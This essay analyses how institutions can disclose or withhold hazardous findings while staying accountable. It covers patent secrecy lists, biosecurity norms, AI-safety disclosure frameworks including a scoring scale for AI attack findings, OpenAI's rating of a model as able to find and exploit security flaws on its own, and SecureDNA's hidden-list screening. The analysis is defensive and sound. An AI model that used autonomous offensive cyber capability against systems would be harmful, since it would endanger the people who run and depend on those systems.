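The list's catch-all entry made this riskier. It covered any new device or method that had possible military uses and went well beyond the state of the art, so an inventor who had avoided every specific entry could still have received an order.

When authors change a paper to satisfy a journal's rule, this does harm only if the paper is still dangerous. If a journal refuses papers that contain a complete recipe for a toxin, an author can avoid refusal by leaving out the recipe, which is what the journal wanted. But if the journal refuses papers that mention weapons, an author can delete the word and still publish the recipe. Publishing this second rule would make it useless, but it would be a bad rule even if it were kept secret.

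An institution can publish a limit and still deal with people who exploit it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and this threshold is public. Criminals split large sums into smaller deposits to avoid the report, so Congress made that a crime. Banks must also report smaller transactions that look suspicious. A journal can't make evasion a crime, but it can publish its usual limits and reserve the right to refuse a paper that falls just outside them.

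### Rules that nobody outside can read

Critics of secret criteria often call them secret law, because people have to live under rules they can't read. The Energy Department tried to answer this objection in advance in its letter, which said the guide was internal because it didn't regulate the public. That description is fair, since the government reviewers who apply the guide have copies.

The patent list is harder to defend in this way. Nestor notes that the patent application form refers inventors to a regulation on secrecy orders that doesn't explain what might threaten national security. In the 1970s, nothing in it would have warned the inventor of an inflatable raft. But inventors don't go to prison for breaking the list, because their duty to keep quiet begins only when they receive a secrecy order.

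Keeping the list of sensitive subjects secret can lead to the disclosures the list is meant to prevent, because an inventor who doesn't know that a subject is sensitive has no reason to apply for a patent before publishing. US law lets inventors describe or sell an invention up to a year before applying, and Nestor argues that a reform that took effect in 2013 made this more attractive. In 1979 the director of the National Security Agency said of one inventor that there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if he had published in an academic journal. Nestor considers removing the grace period for sensitive inventions, but thinks this would be fair only if the government published some version of the list.

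Keeping the criteria secret is a bigger problem for research than for patents. Patent examiners check every application, but a scientist usually decides alone whether to post a paper online, and has to be able to read the criteria to use them.

Outsiders also can't correct mistakes in a rule they haven't seen. Ordinary rooftop solar panels now exceed 20 per cent efficiency, so if the old entry still applies, examiners must be sending the armed forces many unremarkable inventions. Somebody has probably changed it, but the 2009 entries are blacked out, so nobody outside can check. An inventor can ask the government to lift an order, but Nestor thinks such requests are unlikely to succeed when the inventor may not know what caused the order.

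Even people inside the system can find secret criteria hard to follow. In its 1991 account, the Patent Office complained that one type of order specified an invention's level of secrecy but not which parts were secret, so the owner had to treat the whole application as classified. It added that officials often imposed this type because the inventor's lawyer had a security clearance, even when the inventor had none. Secret guidance doesn't make reviewers consistent either. Wellerstein found that two reviewers had released different halves of the same memo.

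Secret criteria can also serve the interests of those who write them. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out that nobody outside government can tell how far invention secrecy extends while the criteria remain unreleased. In 2012, according to the Federation's *Invention Secrecy*, the Patent Office asked the public whether it should also block patents that might harm the nation's economic security, which made the question more pressing. If officials had instead quietly stretched an entry on the list to protect an American industry, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing. The 1971 edition contains no evidence that they had done so, though a congressional committee concluded in 1980 that the system was "heavily weighted against private inventors".

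In 2008 the UK released its own list of technologies that might lead to secrecy for a patent application, with very few redactions. Nestor doubts that the American redactions are necessary because he presumes that the two lists are similar, partly because the countries have a reciprocal arrangement for handling sensitive patents. The presumption is reasonable, but an adversary would be most interested in the differences between the lists.

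The Defense Department has published part of a related document, the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which the Patent Office also used for screening. In 1986 the list came in a secret edition of about 500 pages and a public one of about 100. The public edition was meant to tell people which areas of technology might be sensitive, so an inventor could learn to be careful without learning everything the examiners knew.

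### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have mostly rejected secrecy about how their systems work. The principle that Bonatti and colleagues borrowed from them dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. He argued that only the key, the word or number that sets the cipher for a particular message, should have to stay secret. A whole army uses the cipher, so the enemy will probably capture a copy eventually. If a key leaks, the army can choose another the same day, but replacing the cipher could take years.

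The principle works for ciphers because a soldier picks the key at random, so the design reveals nothing about it. Applied to disclosure frameworks, the principle seems to require publishing the criteria, but these often depend on the hazards. Publishing a list of feared experiments is more like selling a combination lock whose manual gives two of the four digits, which leaves a thief 100 combinations to try instead of 10,000.

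Kerckhoffs's principle suits the procedure and a general test such as "significant threat to public health", so an institution can publish both and lose almost nothing. Specific entries based on private knowledge are partly like a secret key and partly like the design of the system, so the principle alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish them.

His reasons for the principle still apply to those entries, and they count against relying on secrecy. Many people need to read the criteria. The Patent Office had about 50 examiners in 1991, and the Energy Department let its staff copy the declassification guide locally, with a form for recording who received copies. A leak would also be permanent. An army can replace a leaked key, but a laboratory whose list of 8 research directions leaks can't change which one is dangerous.

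An institution that hides its criteria should write them as if an adversary will eventually read them. That favours including few specific entries, giving those only to the reviewers who need them, and leaving out anything a reviewer could work out from a general rule.

### Unwritten rules in biosecurity

Criteria that nobody has written down can be as hard to follow as secret ones. People who work on preventing engineered pandemics often avoid discussing particular threats, and some have complained about the effect on newcomers. Senior researchers disagree about what is safe to say. They may also be unable to explain why an idea is dangerous without spreading it, so a newcomer who makes a mistake may never find out what it was.

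According to these critics, junior researchers respond by deferring to senior ones without understanding their reasons. Many settle on a few projects that everyone seems to approve of, such as protective equipment or ultraviolet air disinfection, and leave other defences unexplored.

The critics also say the silence makes it harder to persuade governments. Powered respirators for 1 per cent of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each, and they would need replacing after roughly five years. An official asked to spend that much will want to know which disease would justify it. If advocates refuse to say, the official has to either trust them or refuse the money.

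These complaints come from a handful of people, and nobody seems to have measured how common the problem is. One grant-maker in the field shared the concern but thought much of the secrecy had nothing to do with dangerous information, and came instead from the time it takes to write things up or from worries about donors and public relations.

The critics have suggested a cautious written manual, and a trusted adviser whom newcomers could text to ask whether an idea is safe to discuss. An adversary could read the manual too. The adviser would reveal much less by giving one answer at a time to one person, but nobody but the adviser could check whether two people who asked about the same idea got the same answer.

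## Publishing the procedure but not the decisions

An institution that doesn't want secret rules can publish how it makes decisions and keep the decisions private. Exam boards do something similar when they publish their marking schemes and appeal rules but not each candidate's marks. Outsiders can judge whether the procedure is sensible, and researchers know what will happen to their work, but the institution doesn't tell adversaries which findings it has withheld.

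Publishing the procedure reveals almost nothing, but reviewers need criteria as well as steps. Four frameworks for biology and AI research, published between 2022 and 2026, all contain some of both. They differ mainly in how much outsiders learn about a decision once it is made.

### Admitting that there are secrets

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) contains the AI safety company's internal rules for secrecy. Conjecture worried about discoveries that would help others build more capable AI sooner, so it sorted its projects into three levels. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, a looser group such as the whole company could know about a private one, and anyone could know about a public one.

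Conjecture kept the circles small because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If 30 people each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74 per cent, and at 95 per cent each it falls to 21 per cent. Every secret or private project therefore had a document listing who knew about it. Conjecture called this document a minor security hazard, presumably because anyone who stole it would know whom to approach.

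Making a project secret was much easier than releasing it. Anyone could ask for secrecy, and the coordinator, who was also the chief executive, had to justify a refusal. Before a private project became public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree. Any new project that could conceivably improve AI capabilities was supposed to start as a secret, so someone who learned that a project was secret learned only that it might affect capabilities.

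Conjecture also published examples of what it considered hazardous. One was letting outsiders know that it was interested in a particular technique for training AI systems faster. The technique was already public, so the company was guarding against an attention hazard.

Conjecture's staff were not supposed to volunteer that they were keeping secrets. If somebody asked directly, they had to admit that they were following a policy and explain why, which the company called "meta-honesty". In one example from the forum post where Conjecture shared the policy, a researcher at a conference asks what the company is working on. The employee can describe the public projects and mention that there are others, even without being involved in any of them. If all employees answer this way, listeners can't use the answer to tell who works on the undisclosed projects, much like a Glomar reply that an agency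 gives to everyone.

Other advice in the post makes a uniform answer less likely. The post recommends that staff usually avoid implying that hazardous information exists and talk about other work instead. If an employee changes the subject only when a conversation approaches a secret, a listener who has read the advice may notice. In another example, an outsider describes an idea related to a secret project. The employee can't discuss the project but may try to find out how far the outsider has got. If the employee asks many questions and offers nothing in return, the outsider might also suspect a secret.

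Conjecture gave three reasons for publishing the policy: readers could hold the company to it, other organisations could share information more confidently under similar rules, and critics could suggest improvements. It left out the section on information security, which was sensible because a description of the company's defences would help a thief much more than a rule about who has to approve a release would.

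### Who decides, and what outsiders hear

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate procedure for a biosecurity centre at RAND, an American research organisation. The lead researcher answers one set of questions before submitting a proposal and a longer set within eight weeks of starting work. At the end of the project, the researcher answers both sets again, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

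The researcher also scores the likelihood and severity of harm, each from 1 to 5. A five-by-five grid converts these scores into one of four risk groups. Depending on the group, the recommendation is to proceed without restrictions, publish the results without hazardous details such as methods, share them only with people who need them, or not do the research.

The centre's leaders make the final decision. They can convene a panel that includes outside experts, but it only advises, and "all decisions remain internal to the Center". Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions consider publishing anonymous case summaries or overall statistics.

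Even statistics can identify a case if the institution is small. If a centre lists ten projects on its website and reports that nine were in the lowest risk group and one was in the next, readers can identify the exception by looking for the paper without a methods section. They could find it without the statistics too, because anyone who reads the paper can see that its methods are missing. An institution can hide a decision completely only if the result is also invisible, as when it shelves a paper that nobody outside has heard of.

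A missing methods section is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because it may reflect one reviewer's fears and not the institution's view. The National Academies reported on a review of a paper by Microsoft and Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA. According to one participant, the reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious could have an outsized influence, because authors tend to keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied.

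*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes telling outsiders about every restriction. Its four levels of disclosure let researchers publish everything, publish a redacted version, share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, or delay its release until the risk has fallen. None of the levels is for material that researchers intend never to release.

A committee has to approve each restriction by completing and signing a template with five parts:

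- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do;
- whether redaction, controlled access or another measure would reduce the risk;
- which level of disclosure applies; and
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

The committee then adds an entry to a public log. The entry lists the level of disclosure, the date for reconsideration, the categories of material withheld and the names of the people who signed. Anyone can challenge the restriction, and a second committee reviews it if they do. At least half of the second committee's members must have taken no part in the original decision.

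| Framework | What readers can see | What stays private | What outsiders hear about a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | The levels of secrecy, who decides, examples of hazards | Secret projects, security arrangements | That the company has secrets, if they ask |
| Atanda and colleagues | The steps, scoring method, risk groups and recommended actions | Assessments of individual projects | Perhaps anonymous summaries or statistics |
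| Navaie | The template, the levels of disclosure, the rules for committees and appeals | The restricted material | The level, date, categories and signatures |
| Failure-First | A complete scoring scale | Working details of attacks | Full scores for five findings |

### The D-Score

Failure-First has the most precise criteria of the four. It calls its scale the D-Score, short for Disclosure Risk Score. Before publishing a finding, researchers score it from 0 to 3 on four dimensions:

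| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | A general pattern | A category of attack and its general mechanism | Enough method for an expert to reproduce it | Complete details, ready to copy |
| Reproducibility | Nobody could reproduce it from the disclosure alone | An expert could, with moderate effort | A technically competent non-expert could | Anyone with access to the AI system could |
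| Target scope | No deployed systems | A specific version or configuration | A family of models or one industry | Most or all models in a category |
| Defence availability | A tested defence is ready | Partial defences exist | No tested defence exists, but one looks possible | No defence is known, and the weakness is structural |

The last dimension runs in the opposite direction from its name, since a high score means that defenders have less available to them. The researchers add up the four scores, and the total determines what they should do:

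| Total | Risk | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Low | Publish in full |
| 4–6 | Moderate | Publish the general method and share working details only under an agreement |
| 7–9 | High | Tell the affected companies, standards bodies and regulators first, then publish only the general pattern |
| 10–12 | Critical | Withhold |

Failure-First weights the dimensions equally, on the grounds that unequal weights could conceal the preferences of whoever chose them. It acknowledges that this can produce odd results. A finding with scores of 0, 0, 3 and 3 has the same total as one with 2, 2, 1 and 1, but only the second would help an attacker.

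A score can also change, so researchers should reassess a finding if someone develops a defence, another group publishes the same result, the affected systems become more or less common, or an attack happens. After twelve months, they should also reassess every finding that scored 7 or more.

### What one published tier reveals

Suppose a project announces only that it has put a finding in the top tier. With four possible scores on each of four dimensions, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible patterns. The top tier requires a total of at least 10, which is at most two points below the maximum. One pattern has the maximum total, four are one point below it, and ten are two points below it, so the announcement narrows the 256 patterns to 15.

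In 10 of those 15 patterns, the score for defence availability is 3. If all 256 patterns were equally likely at first, the announcement raises the chance that no defence is known from 25 per cent (64 in 256) to 67 per cent (10 in 15). The other tiers say much less about dangers of this kind:

| Tier | Number of patterns | Chance of a 3 on defence availability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any announcement | 256 | 25% |
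| 0–3 | 35 | 3% |
| 4–6 | 115 | 17% |
| 7–9 | 91 | 37% |
| 10–12 | 15 | 67% |

The top tier holds the findings the project most wants to protect. It is also the smallest tier, so announcing that a finding belongs to it narrows the possibilities the most. The announcement reduces a reader's uncertainty about the pattern from 8 bits to about 3.9, while announcing the second tier, which covers 115 patterns, reduces it only to about 6.8.

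Real findings won't be spread evenly over the 256 patterns. If only 10 per cent of findings score 3 on defence, scores of 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, and the other dimensions are as before, the announcement raises the chance of a 3 from 10 to 40 per cent. If instead the reader knows that the finding is a complete, working attack, so its specificity must be 3, the chance rises from 25 to 60 per cent. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but the reader learns a good deal in each case.

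Some conclusions need no assumption about how common the patterns are. The finding is at most two points short of the maximum, so it can't score 0 on anything, and the reader can be sure that the scorers knew of no tested defence that was ready to use. At least two of the four scores must also be 3. The scorers could still be mistaken, as the journal was about the botulinum antitoxin.

Failure-First makes this arithmetic unnecessary for one finding in its top tier by publishing all four scores, which are 1 for specificity and 3 for each of the others. Its table rules out publishing a finding with that total in any form, but the project published a general description of this one and withheld only the working details. It also published a finding that scored 6, explaining that the low scores for specificity and reproducibility made it useless to an attacker.

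Both decisions may be sensible, but neither follows the table. An outsider can see this only because Failure-First published the decisions as well as the scale. If it had published only the scale, readers would probably have assumed it withheld everything that scored 10 or more.

### Logging a restriction without defeating it

Navaie claims that publishing a restriction's existence and basic rationale makes the decision auditable "without defeating the restriction itself". The D-Score example is consistent with a narrow reading of this claim, because a reader who has narrowed a finding down to 15 patterns still has no instructions for carrying out an attack.

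But a log entry can help an adversary even if it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Suppose a laboratory that tests burglar alarms uses the D-Score and logs that it is withholding a way to disable one named brand, and that the method scored in the top tier. A burglar who reads the entry still doesn't know how to disable the alarm, but does know that it can be done, that the manufacturer probably has no remedy, and which brand to take apart.

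Navaie's log doesn't include a danger score or require a product name, so it would reveal less than this. How much less depends on what committees write in each part of an entry.

The level of disclosure is fairly safe to publish. The proposal lets researchers restrict material to protect trade secrets as well as to prevent misuse, so a reader who sees only the level can't be sure the material is dangerous. Including the reason in the entry removes that uncertainty.

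It isn't clear how detailed the reason would be. Navaie's description of the committee's work lists only the level, date, categories and signatures in the log, but elsewhere the public log also records why the committee withheld the material and who can have access to it. An adversary would learn almost nothing from a phrase such as "risk of misuse", but a great deal from a reason as specific as the botulinum journal's, that no antitoxin existed, if it weren't already public.

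A date for reconsideration reveals little if every restriction comes up for review after the same period, because it shows only when the committee met. If the committee then extends the restriction, readers can infer that the committee is still worried. A condition such as "until the manufacturer issues a repair" can reveal more than a date, because it shows that there is no repair yet.

The signatures are the hardest part to make safe. Navaie wants committee members to sign their decisions, both to give them a reason to take care and to let a challenger know whom to address. But each committee normally includes an outside expert on the subject. If that expert has spent twenty years studying one kind of alarm, their name is enough to reveal what the laboratory tested.

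A careful committee could avoid most of these leaks by keeping its entries general. An auditor could then check that a committee existed, that it had the right members and that it reconsidered the restriction on time, but couldn't tell from the log whether the danger was real or whether the committee had treated two similar findings the same way. So the claim is most plausible for entries that allow only a modest audit.

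Navaie argues for the claim but doesn't test it. In a trial of the paper's scoring system for research practices, the main coder scored eight well-known papers and a second coder scored three of them. The two coders agreed on 83 per cent of the scores they both gave. This is some evidence that people can apply the system consistently, but it doesn't show what an adversary could learn from a log.

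### A published result: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published both the criteria and the result in a prominent case. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability so the company can plan what to do when a model reaches them. The framework covers AI models rather than research findings, so it isn't a disclosure framework, but announcing a result under it raises the same question about what readers can infer.

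In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models one level lower, at High. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company had since gathered more evidence and now believed the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

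OpenAI explained that a model at this threshold, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown weaknesses and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing each step. Readers who knew the framework could have inferred most of this from the word "Critical" alone.

They also learned that such a model existed. A rival developer or a hostile government could conclude that the goal was achievable. Flyorov drew the same conclusion from missing papers, but the announcement was much better evidence. A thief could conclude that this model was particularly worth stealing. The announcement didn't identify any flaws the model had found or explain how to build a similar one.

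The September statement gave adversaries only a short head start, because customers could soon try the released model. The August notice was less certain but probably more revealing, because outsiders could not yet test the model.

OpenAI said in August that it was sharing the news to be transparent with the public and with people who work on security. The security workers gained some time to prepare, although they couldn't fix particular flaws without knowing what they were. The public could also now hold the company to a standard, because OpenAI had stated that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release.

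Those safeguards included stricter isolation of the model and encryption of saved copies, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI's public safety document for the model (2026) has a dated list of changes, which shows, for example, that on 22 September the company added results from updated tests.

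The public probably gained more than adversaries did. OpenAI was about to release the model, so it couldn't have hidden the capability for long, and the warning was useful to many people who run computer systems. The case for an announcement is weaker when a laboratory never intends to release a top-tier finding. An adversary can't test such a finding, so the announcement might be the only evidence that it exists.

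The announcement also makes any later silence suspicious, just as an honest denial makes a later Glomar reply suspicious. OpenAI can avoid this by reporting a cyber level for every model, but then it can't withhold an awkward result.

The announcement doesn't show whether the rating was right, because readers can't repeat OpenAI's own tests or the expert assessments it relied on. The rating was inconvenient for OpenAI because it required stronger safeguards, which gives some reason to believe it. But it also made the model look exceptionally capable, so publishing it is only weak evidence of candour.

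### A sound procedure or a show of one

An institution can publish a careful procedure and then ignore it. If it keeps its decisions private, outsiders can't tell from the document whether it follows the procedure.

Conjecture relied mostly on its reputation, writing in its forum post "shame on us if we break this principle". But its policy gave outsiders few chances to find out if it did. They had a say in whether a private project became public but not in whether a project became secret, so the policy guarded against careless releases more than against needless secrecy. The policy was explicitly limited to dangerous information and excluded threats to the company's image, and staff were to review it every quarter. An employee could therefore object if a manager used it to hide something merely embarrassing, but outsiders would not know that this had happened.

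Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fall short. They recommend that an official or committee monitor whether researchers complete their assessments, and that institutions consider recording decisions and reasons. They also describe the expert panel as a safeguard, but the leaders decide whether a case is difficult enough to need the panel and can overrule its advice. A leader who wanted a particular answer could therefore choose not to convene it.

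Failure-First asks both the researcher who produced a finding and an independent ethics reviewer to score it, because researchers tend to underrate the risks of their own work. They must discuss any dimension on which their scores differ by more than two points. But the scale runs only from 0 to 3, so this happens only when one scorer chooses 0 and the other 3. If the researcher gives a finding 1 on all four dimensions and the reviewer gives it 3 on each, the totals are 4 and 12. A total of 4 calls for publishing the general method and a total of 12 for withholding the finding, but the scorers don't have to discuss their disagreement.

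Anyone can discover this flaw by reading the published scale, without seeing any decisions. That supports Failure-First's reply to the objection, that publishing its instruments lets others evaluate its choices. Readers can tell whether a procedure is well designed, which is worth knowing even if they can't tell whether anybody follows it. Failure-First concedes that its reply is "not sufficient".

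The five scored findings don't settle the matter either. Failure-First says the scale's recommendations match its existing practice, but acknowledges that it designed the scale to do so. It has not measured how often different people give the same finding the same scores.

Navaie gives the most detailed reply, proposing seven measures against empty compliance. The most demanding are random checks of published materials and a lottery that selects important safety claims for independent testing. Authors would also publish digital fingerprints of their files, so that nobody could quietly change them before a check, and disclose any special access that other researchers lack. The other three measures are the log of restrictions, a public channel for reporting errors, and minimum requirements for what reports on attempts to break a system must contain.

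Random checks can deter cheating even if they are rare. For example, if a conference checks 5 per cent of papers and a laboratory submits ten with fabricated materials, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the conference will check at least one of them. But a checker who sees only the public materials can't judge a decision to withhold the rest, so random checks can deter cheating on restricted findings only if the checkers can see those findings in confidence.

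The rules also don't guarantee that the committee is independent. They normally require an outside expert, but they let a company use its internal safety team instead if the relevant knowledge is proprietary. A named outsider is still required for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk and for claims used to justify releasing a system. For less important claims, the company's own staff could apparently fill every seat.

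Navaie accepts that a rich organisation could still produce convincing but hollow paperwork, and argues only that the measures would make this more visible and more expensive. The measures would also be expensive for honest laboratories, which would fall behind any competitors that didn't adopt them. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences, funders or regulators make them compulsory.

Independent checking seems to be rare even for unrestricted research. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small, and only one person coded it. But if researchers seldom check one another's published claims, a written procedure is unlikely to get outsiders to check the withheld ones unless a funder, publisher or regulator requires it.

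## Ways to reveal less while still being checked

Outsiders can check a decision only if they see some of it, and an adversary can see whatever the public sees. An institution can reveal less to adversaries while still letting outsiders check its decisions by describing its fears in general terms, hiding dangerous items among harmless ones, or comparing items with a list that nobody can read. It can also prove mathematically that it followed its rules, or show the hazards to a few trusted people.

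### Effects instead of names

Criteria can describe harmful outcomes without naming the organisms or techniques the authors have in mind, as the US policy of July 2026 mostly does.

The US policies of 2012 and 2014 covered 15 named agents and seven kinds of experiment, which makes 105 combinations. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reports that several experts called this coverage both too broad and too narrow. Some work on listed agents was harmless, and the microbiologist Michael Imperiale asked what the policy would do about "technologies that we haven't thought of yet".

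The government wrote a broader policy in 2024. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, withdrew its notice on how to apply the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

The policy of 20 July 2026, which ASPR publishes, replaces all of these. It bans federal funding for research with a biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include an agent that spreads more easily and one that resists treatment. The definition of an agent covers any microorganism or toxin that can cause disease or other harm.

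An adversary learns less from the seven outcomes than from a list of named microbes. If 1,000 microbes could cause disease (an invented figure), a list of 15 suggests that an adversary can ignore the other 985, while the seven outcomes don't rule out any. Broad criteria also leave fewer gaps for an adversary to find, because they immediately cover a newly discovered virus.

The reviewer also loses precision. Anyone can check whether a bacterium is on a list, but the new policy's test is whether experts would expect an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and experts can disagree about that. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned research can lose up to five years of federal funding, so some will probably avoid useful work that looks close to being banned.

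The government still publishes a list of certain dangerous microbes and toxins, because the new policy leaves the rules of the Federal Select Agent Program in force. The program regulates laboratories that hold anything on the list, and a laboratory can't tell whether it needs permission to keep a microbe unless the rules name it. The change of approach therefore hides little from an adversary today. Its main benefit for secrecy will come when officials start to worry about something that no public list mentions.

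Even then, the policy directs a new review body to write its own criteria for judging proposals, and those may be more specific than the seven outcomes. The footnote on mirror organisms also stands out more in a general document than it would on a list of 15 items.

The system is not yet fully running. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until NIH sets its own requirements. Counting from 20 July, agencies have until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, though another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, or until mid-January 2027.

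### Hiding hazards among harmless items

A Glomar reply, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist, reveals less if an agency also gives it when there are no records. An institution can get a similar effect by withholding some randomly chosen harmless items as decoys.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 findings and 20 of them are hazardous. It withholds all 20 and draws lots to withhold 10 per cent of the 980 harmless ones, which adds 98 decoys. A reader who knows the policy should now put the chance that a withheld finding is hazardous at 20 in 118, or 17 per cent. If h is the share of findings that are hazardous and r is the share of harmless ones that the laboratory withholds, the general formula is

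P(hazardous | withheld) = h / (h + r(1 − h))

| Share of harmless findings withheld | Decoys | Chance that a withheld finding is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 98 | 17% |
| 20% | 196 | 9% |
| 39% | 382 | 5% |
| All | 980 | 2% |

The first decoys help the most. Cutting the figure from 100 to 17 per cent takes 98 decoys, while cutting it from 9 to 5 per cent takes nearly twice as many. In the last row the laboratory publishes nothing, so a reader can predict every refusal and learns nothing from it.

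Reaching 5 per cent takes 19 decoys for each hazard, so the method needs fewer decoys in total where hazards are rare. They seem to be rare at journals. The National Academies record that *Nature* sent six papers for a technical assessment of their risks in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none on those grounds. But each decoy would be a sound, harmless paper, and a journal that rejected it would have to let its authors believe it might be dangerous.

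Repeated requests can undo the protection. Suppose the laboratory draws lots again each time somebody asks for the same finding. It always refuses to release a hazardous finding, but refuses a harmless one only one time in ten, so it would refuse a harmless one three times in a row only once in 1,000. After one refusal, the chance that the finding is hazardous is 17 per cent. After two it is 67 per cent, and after three it is 95 per cent. The laboratory can prevent this by drawing once for each finding and keeping the result.

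Related requests are harder to handle. A dangerous project might produce three papers, and the laboratory would withhold all of them. If it draws lots separately for each paper, it withholds all three from a harmless project only once in 1,000 times, so a reader who sees three refusals is again 95 per cent sure that the project is dangerous. Drawing lots for whole projects avoids this, provided the laboratory knows which findings belong together, but an adversary may spot a connection it missed.

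The decoys must also look dangerous. If readers can tell from the titles that nine-tenths of the decoys are harmless, the chance that each remaining item is a hazard rises from 17 to 67 per cent. The laboratory therefore has to choose decoys from research that resembles the hazards, such as work on vaccines against the same viruses, which may be the research defenders most need.

Shmatikov mentions another use of chance, adding random noise to a database's answers. This works for salary totals, where an approximate figure is still useful, but not for an account of a virus, where errors would mislead defenders.

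### Screening DNA against a hidden list

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Comparing the order with a list of hazards seems to require someone to see both. But the order may be a trade secret, and a copy of the list could help people evade the check.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free service that makes the comparison without showing either side's information to the other. It uses a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a code that nobody can directly turn back into the text. The same text always gives the same code, so two parties can look for matches by comparing codes.

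A plain hash is too weak for short pieces of DNA, because an attacker can compute the code for every likely piece and look up the answer. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this only if neither party holds the key. SecureDNA therefore gives the key to separate computers called keyservers, and a check proceeds in five steps:

1. The company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, most of them 30 or 42 DNA letters long, and converts each piece into a number.
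2. It disguises each number by raising it to a random power, and sends the result to the keyservers.
3. The keyservers raise the disguised number to another power, which is the secret key, and send it back.
4. The software removes its own random power, which leaves the original number raised to the key.
5. It sends this code to a database that stores the hazards in the same form, and the database reports whether any of them match.

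Ordinary arithmetic shows how the company can remove the disguise after the keyservers have applied their key. Suppose a piece of DNA becomes the number 2 and the company chooses the power 3, so it sends 8. The keyservers' secret power is 5, so they return 8⁵, or 32,768. The company takes the cube root and gets 32, which is 2⁵. The keyservers never receive the 2 or send the 5. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the key, but SecureDNA uses a form of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to do so.

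Anyone who held the whole key could hash every possible piece and decode both the orders and the list, so the designers split the key into shares held by separate keyservers. With five keyservers, for example, they can require any three to cooperate on each calculation, while any two together learn nothing about the key. The keyservers replace their shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three of them between one change and the next.

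Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. Over 99 per cent of the sequences passed, and every gene the system rejected was closely related to a listed hazard. The database also signs a dated receipt stating how many pieces it checked and against which version of the list, so a company can later prove that it screened an order.

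The database operator still learns the length of each order, which coded entries it matched, and possibly whether different customers ordered the same pieces. Customers also learn a yes-or-no fact about the list from each reply. There are about 10¹⁸ possible pieces of 30 letters, so trying them all at the prototype's full capacity of 10 billion letters a year would take more than 100 million years. But someone who already suspects that a particular sequence is on the list can confirm it with one query. The designers limit the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns in them, which makes a long series of guesses harder but doesn't stop someone from confirming a single guess.

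This hardly mattered in 2024, because every hazard in the database was already public and a rejected customer could see which one the order had matched. But the designers hoped that scientists could eventually add new threats without announcing them. A customer whose rejected order matched no public hazard would then learn that somebody had privately judged the sequence dangerous.

In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) examined the published code and found a weakness in how parts of the system identified one another, which the designers fixed in version 1.1.0. The SecureDNA team told them that keeping the list secret was not very important because most known hazards are already in public documents. Secrecy matters for the few new hazards and for the choice of variants that the system looks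 for. Sherman and colleagues considered secrecy an important goal, and pointed out that a much simpler system would be enough without it.

Their analysis also shows that outsiders can check only part of such a design. They could find the weakness because the team had published most of the code, as Kerckhoffs would have recommended, but they couldn't examine the private monitoring on which the team partly relies. A customer also can't tell whether a hidden entry belongs on the list, because the receipt shows only that the company used the list.

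A journal couldn't screen manuscripts this way, because SecureDNA looks for exact matches and two papers can express the same dangerous idea without sharing a sentence. The method suits what Bostrom calls data hazards, such as a genome, much better than idea hazards.

### Proving that an institution followed a hidden rule

Decisions about research usually depend on a rule rather than an exact match. Cryptographic techniques can prove that somebody followed a rule without revealing the case they applied it to, and sometimes without revealing the rule.

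In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) propose using these methods for decisions that computers make about people. They argue that publishing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that it treats people fairly. Publishing the code can also help people get around a rule, as when tax cheats learn what triggers an audit.

The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope on public display. The institution combines a document with a long random number and publishes a code computed from both. Nobody can read the document from the code, and the institution can't later produce a different document that fits. When the institution reveals the document and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check the result against the published code. The random number is essential for short messages, because without it a reader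 could compute the codes for "publish" and "withhold" and see which one the institution had posted.

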